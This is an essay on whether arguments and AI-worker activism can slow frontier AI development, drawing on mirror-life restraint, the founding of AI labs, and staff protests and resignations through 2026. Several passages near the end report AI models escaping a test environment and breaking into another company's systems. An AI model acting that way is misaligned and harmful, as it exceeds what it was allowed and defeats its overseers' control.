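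The biologists reacted very differently from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who barely changed their views after typically spending 80 hours on AI risk. The biologists had a more concrete claim to check, could test much of it against existing experiments on immune receptors and bacterial nutrition, and did the checking themselves. Campaigners might therefore do better to invite AI developers to look for flaws in the argument than to ask them to listen to it.

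But they gave up little by stopping. Adamala and Glass write that very few laboratories wanted to create mirror life, that they know of no unique benefit from it, and that chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without it. The scientists who stopped could drop one goal and continue their careers in synthetic biology. An engineer at a frontier AI developer who accepted an equally good argument for stopping might have to give up most of her work and income.

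Institutions have since followed the scientists. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, and that a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* says that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy that month for preventing anyone in the world from creating them. Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism.

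There is still no binding global ban, and many of the funding rules don't cover privately funded work. Some of the people who wrote the warning say in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined bad actor once the technology exists.

Scientists also disagree about which steps toward a mirror cell should be off limits. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, but the same skills would help someone build one. Some of the danger remains conjecture. According to kz24.news, British government advisers have pointed out that a reversed structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

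The restraint has lasted two years so far, and "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that the technology was at least a decade away. Nobody has yet had to decide against building a mirror cell when it was feasible to build one.

### Technologies that people resisted despite their value

AI Impacts has looked for cases where the temptation was larger. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back over harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

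- **Geoengineering** could cool the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power** met local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. Countries that restrict it forgo benefits worth billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
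- **Vaccine challenge trials** deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts values the trials that nobody ran early in the covid pandemic at trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), by Rick Korzekwa, draws lessons from these cases. Social norms can create strong disincentives, especially when enforceable rules support them. An ethics board gets blamed for approving a trial that goes wrong but gets little credit for one that goes well, so it tends to refuse even if no one has persuaded its members of a particular danger. Scientists have the most influence early in a technology's life.

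That influence can also end a norm. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

The main weakness of these examples, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who was tempted. A technology's value to the world can be much greater than the temptation any one actor resisted. A cooler planet is worth trillions to humanity, but no company can charge humanity for it. A vaccine maker might have gained little from selling its doses two months earlier.

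### How AI compares

The table sets the four scientific cases beside frontier AI.

| | Who had to hold back | Cost of stopping | Visible harm beforehand | Commercial or military value | Detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | Two groups at first, later all American laboratories | Credit and funding | None from fission, but war was close | Enormous military value | Easy for publication, hard for secret work |
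| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Relatively few laboratories | Months of delay | None | Large, but mostly still to come | Fairly hard |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Low for most researchers | None before 2018 | Uncertain | Hard before a birth |
| Mirror life | Very few laboratories | Low | None | Low | Easier while it needs large investment |
| Frontier AI | Several companies, with others close behind | Very high | Some incidents, no global catastrophe | Very high in both | Data centers are visible, but what they train is not |

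Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and mirror life before either had hurt anyone, so researchers can sometimes be persuaded without an accident. In both cases, however, they gave up little by stopping. Fission had the greatest military value of the four cases, and physicists agreed only to keep their results secret. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of military value, the number of laboratories and how much researchers had to give up, but they offer little reason to expect argument alone to overcome incentives as strong as those in AI.

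AI Impacts makes a similar objection to applying its own cases to AI. The taboo on geoengineering held back a field that hardly existed, while many people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but a data center training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. AI companies also expect to capture much more of the value they create. A norm that stops most nuclear plants from being built prevents most of the harm, but a single AI system might endanger the world.

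Grace replies that people overestimate the economic forces behind technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. If small obstacles can delay penicillin for a decade, deliberate opposition might delay AI. She also questions whether dangerous AI is valuable, since a machine that would probably kill its makers is worth nothing to them.

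As in Grace's arms race game, the second argument works only for people who think catastrophe is likely enough. The penicillin example shows that people can neglect a valuable discovery, but nobody is neglecting AI. Grace's remark about acting before the money arrives suggests that the easiest time to slow AI has passed.

### The technologies nobody sees

Any list of such cases is incomplete, because abandoned technologies leave little evidence. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea compares the problem to a bookshelf, where a new book is easier to notice than a missing one. Few people think about the recreational drugs that chemists could have invented but didn't. The physicists' withheld papers are known today largely because Szilard and others kept their letters and historians later gained access to them. A researcher who drops an idea after talking with a colleague may leave no record.

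This makes restraint look rarer than it is. Suppose scientists identify 100 dangerous technologies, build 80 and abandon 20. If historians know about all 80 but only five of the abandoned ones, they will conclude that people abandon about 6% of dangerous technologies, when the true figure is 20%.

AI Impacts' project has the opposite bias because it was designed to find restraint. Some of its uninvestigated candidates, such as airships, may have been worse than the alternatives. Others may not involve real restraint. The Soviet Union secretly continued to develop biological weapons after promising to stop, and it would have looked like a case of successful restraint until the program was exposed.

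For a fairer count, researchers could list the technologies that scientists in, say, 1975 described as feasible, valuable and dangerous, and find out what became of each one. The list would include both the technologies that people built and those they abandoned, because scientists described them before anyone knew the outcome. It would still miss any idea that its inventor thought too dangerous to mention.

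## Warnings that led people to build AI

The people who first worried about superintelligence talked about it openly, and some of their listeners later built AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the rest of the remark, quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

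Altman was answering a critic and may have been teasing. Nobody could test a phrase like "more than anyone else", but documents and testimony support parts of his narrower claims. Anthropic has a similar history.

### Three companies with worried founders

Two of DeepMind's three founders had ties to Yudkowsky's circle. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine super intelligence" and then won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford Martin School seminar notice. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with money from the investor Peter Thiel, and LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, records that Demis Hassabis met Thiel there. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them.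 Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Business Insider reports that he caught Thiel's interest at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, and that Thiel later invested about $2.25 million.

Yudkowsky's writing led Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, to DeepMind. Tallinn was a sceptic until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, although his fund invested only in the later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

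Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of what Google might do with AGI helped create OpenAI the next year. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Elon Musk's court testimony that he had worried Google's co-founder Larry Page was not taking the risks seriously. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

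Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so a noble founding story helped his case. Emails from the time are better evidence, and they support that story. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed making safety a "first-class requirement", as *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* shows. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new project was under way. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published.

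The fear continued after OpenAI was founded. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later had the same fear about him, and told him that an organisation meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" should not have a structure that would let him become the dictator. Musk left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI.

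The trial produced a lot of evidence but no ruling on who had betrayed the mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims.

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI during the pandemic and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He had mixed feelings: he welcomed a safety-focused company, but he also said "this is proliferation".

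### How a warning becomes a business plan

People who warn about superintelligence say that AI could become powerful enough to decide the future and that it might destroy us. An ambitious listener can be more impressed by the first claim than by the second. This is an attention hazard, a danger that comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. ABC News reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology, testified at the OpenAI trial that whichever company built AGI first would have "a very big advantage". Regulators may take this as a reason to intervene, but investors may take it as a reason to buy shares.

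Listeners who take the danger seriously can also decide to build AI if they believe that nobody can stop it. The only choice left is then who builds it, and most people trust themselves more than a rival. Altman reasoned this way in an email of May 2015. According to a commenter on the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, both Altman and Musk had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the danger.

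The founders had largely understood the message. The Singularity Institute itself began in 2000 as an effort to speed up AI and turned to the dangers only later. Many of the early worriers still hoped to build a safe system themselves, and thought roughly that someone careful should build it first. The history of these companies is therefore strong evidence about the effects of that message, but weaker evidence about the effects of a campaign against building superintelligence at all.

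The same reasoning can also lead to one new lab after another. Musk didn't trust Google with AGI, and Amodei's group didn't trust OpenAI to be careful enough. Each new founder needed only to believe that he would be more careful than the people already ahead. Failed attempts at persuasion may also lead to new labs. If the account of Musk's quarrel with Page is accurate, Musk tried to persuade one of the most powerful people in AI to take the risk seriously, failed, and responded by funding a competitor.

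### What would have happened without the warnings

Whether the warnings sped up AI depends on what other people would have done without them. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argues that market forces would have produced AGI eventually, so the choice was whether anyone would warn about it first. Another thinks that people who understood little of the warnings made most of the technical advances, but that OpenAI did speed up AI development.

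The case for a real effect is strongest at DeepMind. Thiel's $2.25 million is tiny by today's standards, but it would have been hard to replace in 2010, when very few investors would have considered such a company. Legg recalls in *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, that AGI was then "lunatic fringe" and that researchers rolled their eyes and walked away.

That scarcity ended after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012 and large technology companies started hiring the people who could build them. Google already had an AI group, Google Brain, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, this work would probably still have led to powerful language models, perhaps a few years later.

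Without the warnings, the founders might also have found another reason to build AI. One commenter on the emails suspects that Musk's story about Page was interchangeable with other complaints, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On this view the warnings were more a justification than a motive, although they also led these men to see AI as the most important thing.

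The warnings probably sped up AI, though nobody can measure well by how much. Suppose AI arrived two years sooner, and each lost year of preparation raised the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The safety work and caution that the warnings inspired would then have to lower the risk by more than four points to leave the world safer.

The number of companies may matter more than the dates. In an April 2026 interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that time to work on safety. He said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas move between companies and keep them close together. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, additional teams usually increase the danger. If Tallinn is right, distrust of one careful builder helped remove the best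 chance any builder would have had to pause, though nobody can know whether Google would have let DeepMind stop.

### Did careful founders make the race safer?

Defenders of these companies can reply that somebody was going to lead the field, and that it was better for the leaders to be people who had heard the warnings. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built safety teams. Tallinn considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. He said it could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis both called for some kind of slowdown, which the heads of an ordinary software company would be unlikely to do.

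By 2023 Tallinn himself had lost faith in the strategy, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed." As an investor, he had aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". But Google put $300 million into Anthropic, more than twice the round that Tallinn had led. His money had helped create a company that attracted other investors, which is nearly the opposite of displacing them. When the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month pause that spring, Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded didn't sign.

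Competition also influenced companies that had started out of concern for safety. In an October 2022 email, which Willison quotes from the trial record, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model about as capable as GPT-3, which would run on consumer hardware, before the company Stability or somebody else did. GPT-3 was already two years old, so the model would not have advanced the frontier, but Altman wrote that releasing it would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. People who worry that others will be careless with AI may still be impatient with criticism of their own plans. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

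Founding companies in the name of safety hasn't made safety a large part of the AI industry's spending. Tallinn estimated in 2026 that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety research. A small amount of good research can still be worth a great deal, so the ratio doesn't prove that founding these companies was a bad bargain.

Fear of AI may even help some AI companies grow. Tallinn believes many of their leaders sincerely worry about extinction, but points out that admitting the risk also helps them recruit, because talented engineers can see the danger and find a boss who dismisses it less credible. If so, a campaign that alarms engineers without turning them against building AI could mainly move them from careless employers to ones that sound careful.

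### Researchers who stop listening

Clumsy persuasion can create opponents as well as competitors. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an advocate who has researched cognitive biases admits to talking to experts as if they were idiots, with "predictably terrible results". The advocate's first conversation about AI risk with a close friend who had worked at DeepMind went badly. In a calmer second conversation, they worked out what they actually disagreed about. The friend accepted that AI might become dangerous but expected it to take about 30 years, if it happened at all, and thought people who worried about it now sounded like a cult.

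The essay criticises advocates for implying that their listeners are stupid and for overstating their certainty. Someone who hears that doom is 99% certain will conclude that the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the number. It describes polarisation as a larger danger. As scientists came to agree that humans were causing climate change, about half of the American public became more sceptical, probably because people are rewarded for sharing the beliefs of those around them.

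This is one person's experience plus an analogy, and no study in this field has counted how many researchers a bad approach has put off. Advocates disagree even about prominent cases. One commenter on the OpenAI emails thinks Yudkowsky's forceful podcast appearances have damaged public understanding, while another recommends reading the listeners' comments before believing this. Still, the harm could be lasting, because a researcher who has dismissed the argument once can later dismiss a much better version by saying she has already heard it.

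Tallinn opposes relying on neighbouring issues such as jobs and children, although the message studies described earlier found that these appeal far more than extinction does. He accepts that the other problems are real, but thinks campaigners should say what they are really worried about. An advocate who wants to stop superintelligence but talks only about copyright and lost jobs is using arguments that would also have counted against many useful inventions. Researchers are most likely to notice this, and they may then distrust the argument about extinction as well.

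### What to check before a campaign starts

Counting how many people a message convinces that AI is dangerous is not enough to assess it. The 2009 conversation convinced Tallinn, and it led him to help fund DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to co-found the Future of Life Institute and a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. An assessor should therefore show a draft message to people like its intended audience and ask an open question about what someone in their position ought to do. Answers such as "join the most careful company" or "start a better one" are a warning sign, even if the same people say they now take the danger seriously.

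One listener who founds an AI company can outweigh many who are persuaded not to build AI. Suppose a talk leads 100 researchers to resign, but others take over 80% of their work, so the field loses the work of 20 people. If another listener starts an AI company with 300 staff, a quarter of whom would otherwise have worked outside AI, the field gains 75 people. The talk has added a net 55 people to AI research, though the resignations make it look like a great success. A pilot with a few dozen volunteers would probably not include such a founder, so the assessor should pay special attention to audiences with the money or reputation to start a company.

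The message also needs to offer such people an alternative to building AI. Altman went from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it first" in consecutive sentences. Listeners who hear a vivid description of the danger, but nothing about how a halt could work, are left with the same two thoughts.

Campaigners can also check whether their audience already knows that AI is powerful. In 2010 that was news, but nearly every investor has now heard it, so warnings aimed at Silicon Valley carry less of an attention hazard than they used to. Governments seem less aware. Tallinn describes most of the world as "asleep at the wheel" and wants it to wake up and use its bargaining power. Hsu, who had recently visited leading AI researchers in China, found them less convinced that AGI is coming, and thinks Beijing could restrain its companies fairly easily if its leaders came to believe in the danger.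 But a government that learns how powerful AI could be might instead start a national project to build it first. Before briefing ministers, campaigners could test the briefing on retired officials and see whether it makes them favor a treaty or a faster AI program.

An assessor should measure hostility as well as agreement, by asking researchers before and after a campaign approaches them whether they are willing to discuss the subject. If 5% change their minds and 15% refuse any further conversation, the campaign may have lost people whom a better messenger could have persuaded.

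## Refusals, resignations and petitions by AI workers

People who build AI can argue with their employers or refuse to do the work. The best-known early refusals concerned military AI, and two of them, both in spring 2018, got results quickly.

### A boycott and a staff revolt

On 4 April 2018, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, which had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media linked the centre to projects such as armed quadcopters (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*). The researchers said they would stop working with any part of KAIST until its president gave assurances ruling out autonomous weapons without meaningful human control (Crowder 2018). He did so almost at once, and they ended the boycott on 9 April (Conn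 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

KAIST may have given up nothing. It denied ever intending to build such weapons, and Toby Walsh, the Australian researcher who organised the boycott, still had "a few question marks" about its plans, according to Fortune (2018). The boycott also could not stop Hanwha from doing any weapons work itself or finding another partner.

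In March 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to leave the project and adopt a clear policy against ever building warfare technology. AI News (2019) reports that at least a dozen employees resigned.

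On 1 June, about three months after the disclosure, Google's executives told staff they would not renew the contract. But The Intercept (2018) reports that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Later in June, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

The data company Palantir took over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019). The handover may have delayed the Pentagon, but nobody has shown by how much. By May 2026 Google had a new contract to supply the Pentagon with AI. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that Google's employees now had limited leverage. The revolt changed one company's conduct for several years but didn't stop the project. A refusal to build superintelligence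 could fail in the same way.

### Where the leverage came from

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes the successes of this period to AI workers' shared culture and the bargaining power their scarce skills gave them.

AI researchers were what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. Nuclear scientists and strategists had formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and posted their papers on the same free websites, which made it easier to agree on a letter and find thousands of people to sign it.

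A side's bargaining power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can bear its own losses. AI companies could not easily replace their specialists or operate with only a few staff. Google also relied on the goodwill of ordinary consumers, so bad publicity worried it more than it would worry Palantir, which sells to large clients. But the workers were also vulnerable, because few belonged to unions and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.

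Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Belfield warned that both advantages might fade as universities trained more specialists and the field grew too large for everyone to know the same people. In 2026 scarcity still protected the top researchers, because few people had the skills for the most sensitive work. Ordinary programmers had less protection, because a strike by programmers hurts a company less if its models can do much of their work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

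Enough of the shared culture survives that more than a thousand employees of rival companies signed a joint statement in July 2026. But OpenAI has grown rapidly. It had about 770 employees in late 2023, and by July 2026 more than 10,000 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Many of the newcomers sell software or run offices, and never belonged to the research community that Belfield described.

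Whether workers succeed depends as much on how much they demand as on how much bargaining power they have. Google earned most of its money from advertising and could drop Maven without damaging its main business. A frontier developer that stopped training more capable models would be giving up the product its investors are paying for. Its employees would need far more bargaining power to achieve that than Google's employees needed in 2018.

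### When OpenAI's staff defeated its board

AI workers' greatest show of strength was a campaign to reinstate a chief executive, not to slow AI. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

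OpenAI had given that board the power to put its mission ahead of profit. The staff had good reasons to resist the board's decision, since the directors had explained very little and many employees were loyal to Altman. They also had money at stake, because his dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty and self-interest both gave employees reason to sign the letter, so nobody can tell from it how much each mattered.

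The threat was credible because the employees would have lost little by leaving. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs where they could have continued the same research. Employees who want to slow AI down can't use this threat, because moving together to another developer would not reduce the number of people working on AI. They would have to stop the work altogether and give up most of their income.

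Owning shares makes this sacrifice much larger. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth about $20 million. A strike that stopped the next model could destroy much of that value, along with the savings of colleagues who never agreed to strike.

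Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if their shares lost their value, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One candidate admitted that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and he thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may help Anthropic find people who would put safety ahead of money, but it may also select people who have learned which answer Anthropic wants.

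### The departures of 2024 and February 2026

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI lost the leaders of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return, left in May 2024. Jan Leike resigned the same week and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

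OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Both leading researchers stayed in the field, and Sutskever's departure led to another AI developer, as earlier disputes over safety had done. OpenAI set up a new safety committee that month, but Altman was one of its members.

That same spring, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Within days of the reports, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements.

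In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had already made its main concession by then, so the press and Kokotajlo's refusal deserve more credit for it than the letter does. The concession did nothing to slow OpenAI's research, but it helped indirectly by making it less risky for other employees to speak out.

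In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". According to PC Gamer, he added that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons, but from a whole series of interconnected crises". The economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, where it had just started testing them.

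Neither resignation visibly changed the pace of development. Hitzig's complaint was about advertising, and Sharma's letter was too general to show what Anthropic would have had to do to satisfy him. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that by September Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks.

### Pacing the Frontier

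On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technology and institutions that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances.

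*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the staff wanted the option to pause or slow down to exist in case the world needed it. They did not ask anyone to do either yet. Their statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

There were 1,134 signers at launch. A copy of that day's list, in akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total had passed 1,300. The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry:

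- **Anthropic:** chief executive Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- **Google:** Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- **Thinking Machines:** chief scientist John Schulman, who had also co-founded OpenAI

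Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the most conspicuous absence.

The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count of the share of each workforce that had signed by that evening.

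| Company | Signers | People listing it as employer on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high, because its signers came from across a much larger company. Senior researchers signed at higher rates than these averages. Still, nine out of ten Anthropic employees did not sign, even though their chief executive had. By comparison, more than nine out of ten OpenAI employees had signed the 2023 letter. Some people may not have heard about the statement in time. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 stayed anonymous, which suggests that many of them saw some risk in signing even a mild statement.

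The mild wording was deliberate, and thezvi thinks it was the right choice. It let people sign without believing that it was time to slow down or that AI might kill everyone. The signers disagreed on these questions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while a colleague who signed said he did not favour stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

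Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but called it "softpedaling". He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Thezvi agreed with Soares's version but thought far fewer people would have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

Critics outside the companies suspected a plot to win favourable regulation or advertise the power of the companies' products. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that some critics are afraid to believe that things are this serious. Sincere employees can still sign something that suits their employer, because a rule that slows every company equally would protect the companies that are already ahead.

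In 2018, Google staff demanded something their managers didn't want to grant. Managers helped write the 2026 letter, which addressed its demand to somebody else. One of thezvi's readers objects that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and that the 2026 letter was unlikely to move a government reluctant to share control of AI with other countries.

Schulman gave a better reason to expect the statement to have some effect. He signed because it helps create common knowledge, meaning that people at each company know that people at the others also see a possible need to coordinate. This could affect what companies do if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they hold back when they expect their rivals to. But signing committed nobody to anything, and a company can endorse coordination while planning to race until it happens. Schulman also wanted the companies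 to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Some lawmakers wanted the same, but they asked the companies to act, whereas the companies' employees had asked the government to act first. In early September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

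OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer. Nolan's report on Anthropic attributes the pauses partly to the concern behind the statement, but a simpler explanation is that both companies had just discovered their models breaking into real systems. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

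Jacob Coxon, one of the signers at Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood it but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

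Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. His warning was about what competition would lead it to do later.

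Two colleagues who did not resign backed parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and, in the same reply, gave his own estimate of the odds of extinction, mentioned earlier. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

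According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. But by then the summer's hacking incidents had made the argument easier to believe.

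The posts also gave other employees an opening, and some began urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, according to Isaac and Conger in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay saying "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of models", and Altman and Musk quickly agreed.

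These are changes in what executives said. It is harder to find anything the companies did because of Coxon. Both had paused some of their work before he resigned. Soon after the resignation, Altman did say that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. Nolan reported the morning after Coxon's post that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards the following year, which favours the second explanation. Anthropic carried on with its own share sale.

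Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then, as paddo describes it, published a plan to keep building. In paddo's view, the two men never really disagreed about the facts. If so, more evidence of danger may do little to change what Anthropic's leaders do. To change course, they would need to believe that their rivals will slow down too, or that racing is wrong even if their rivals continue.

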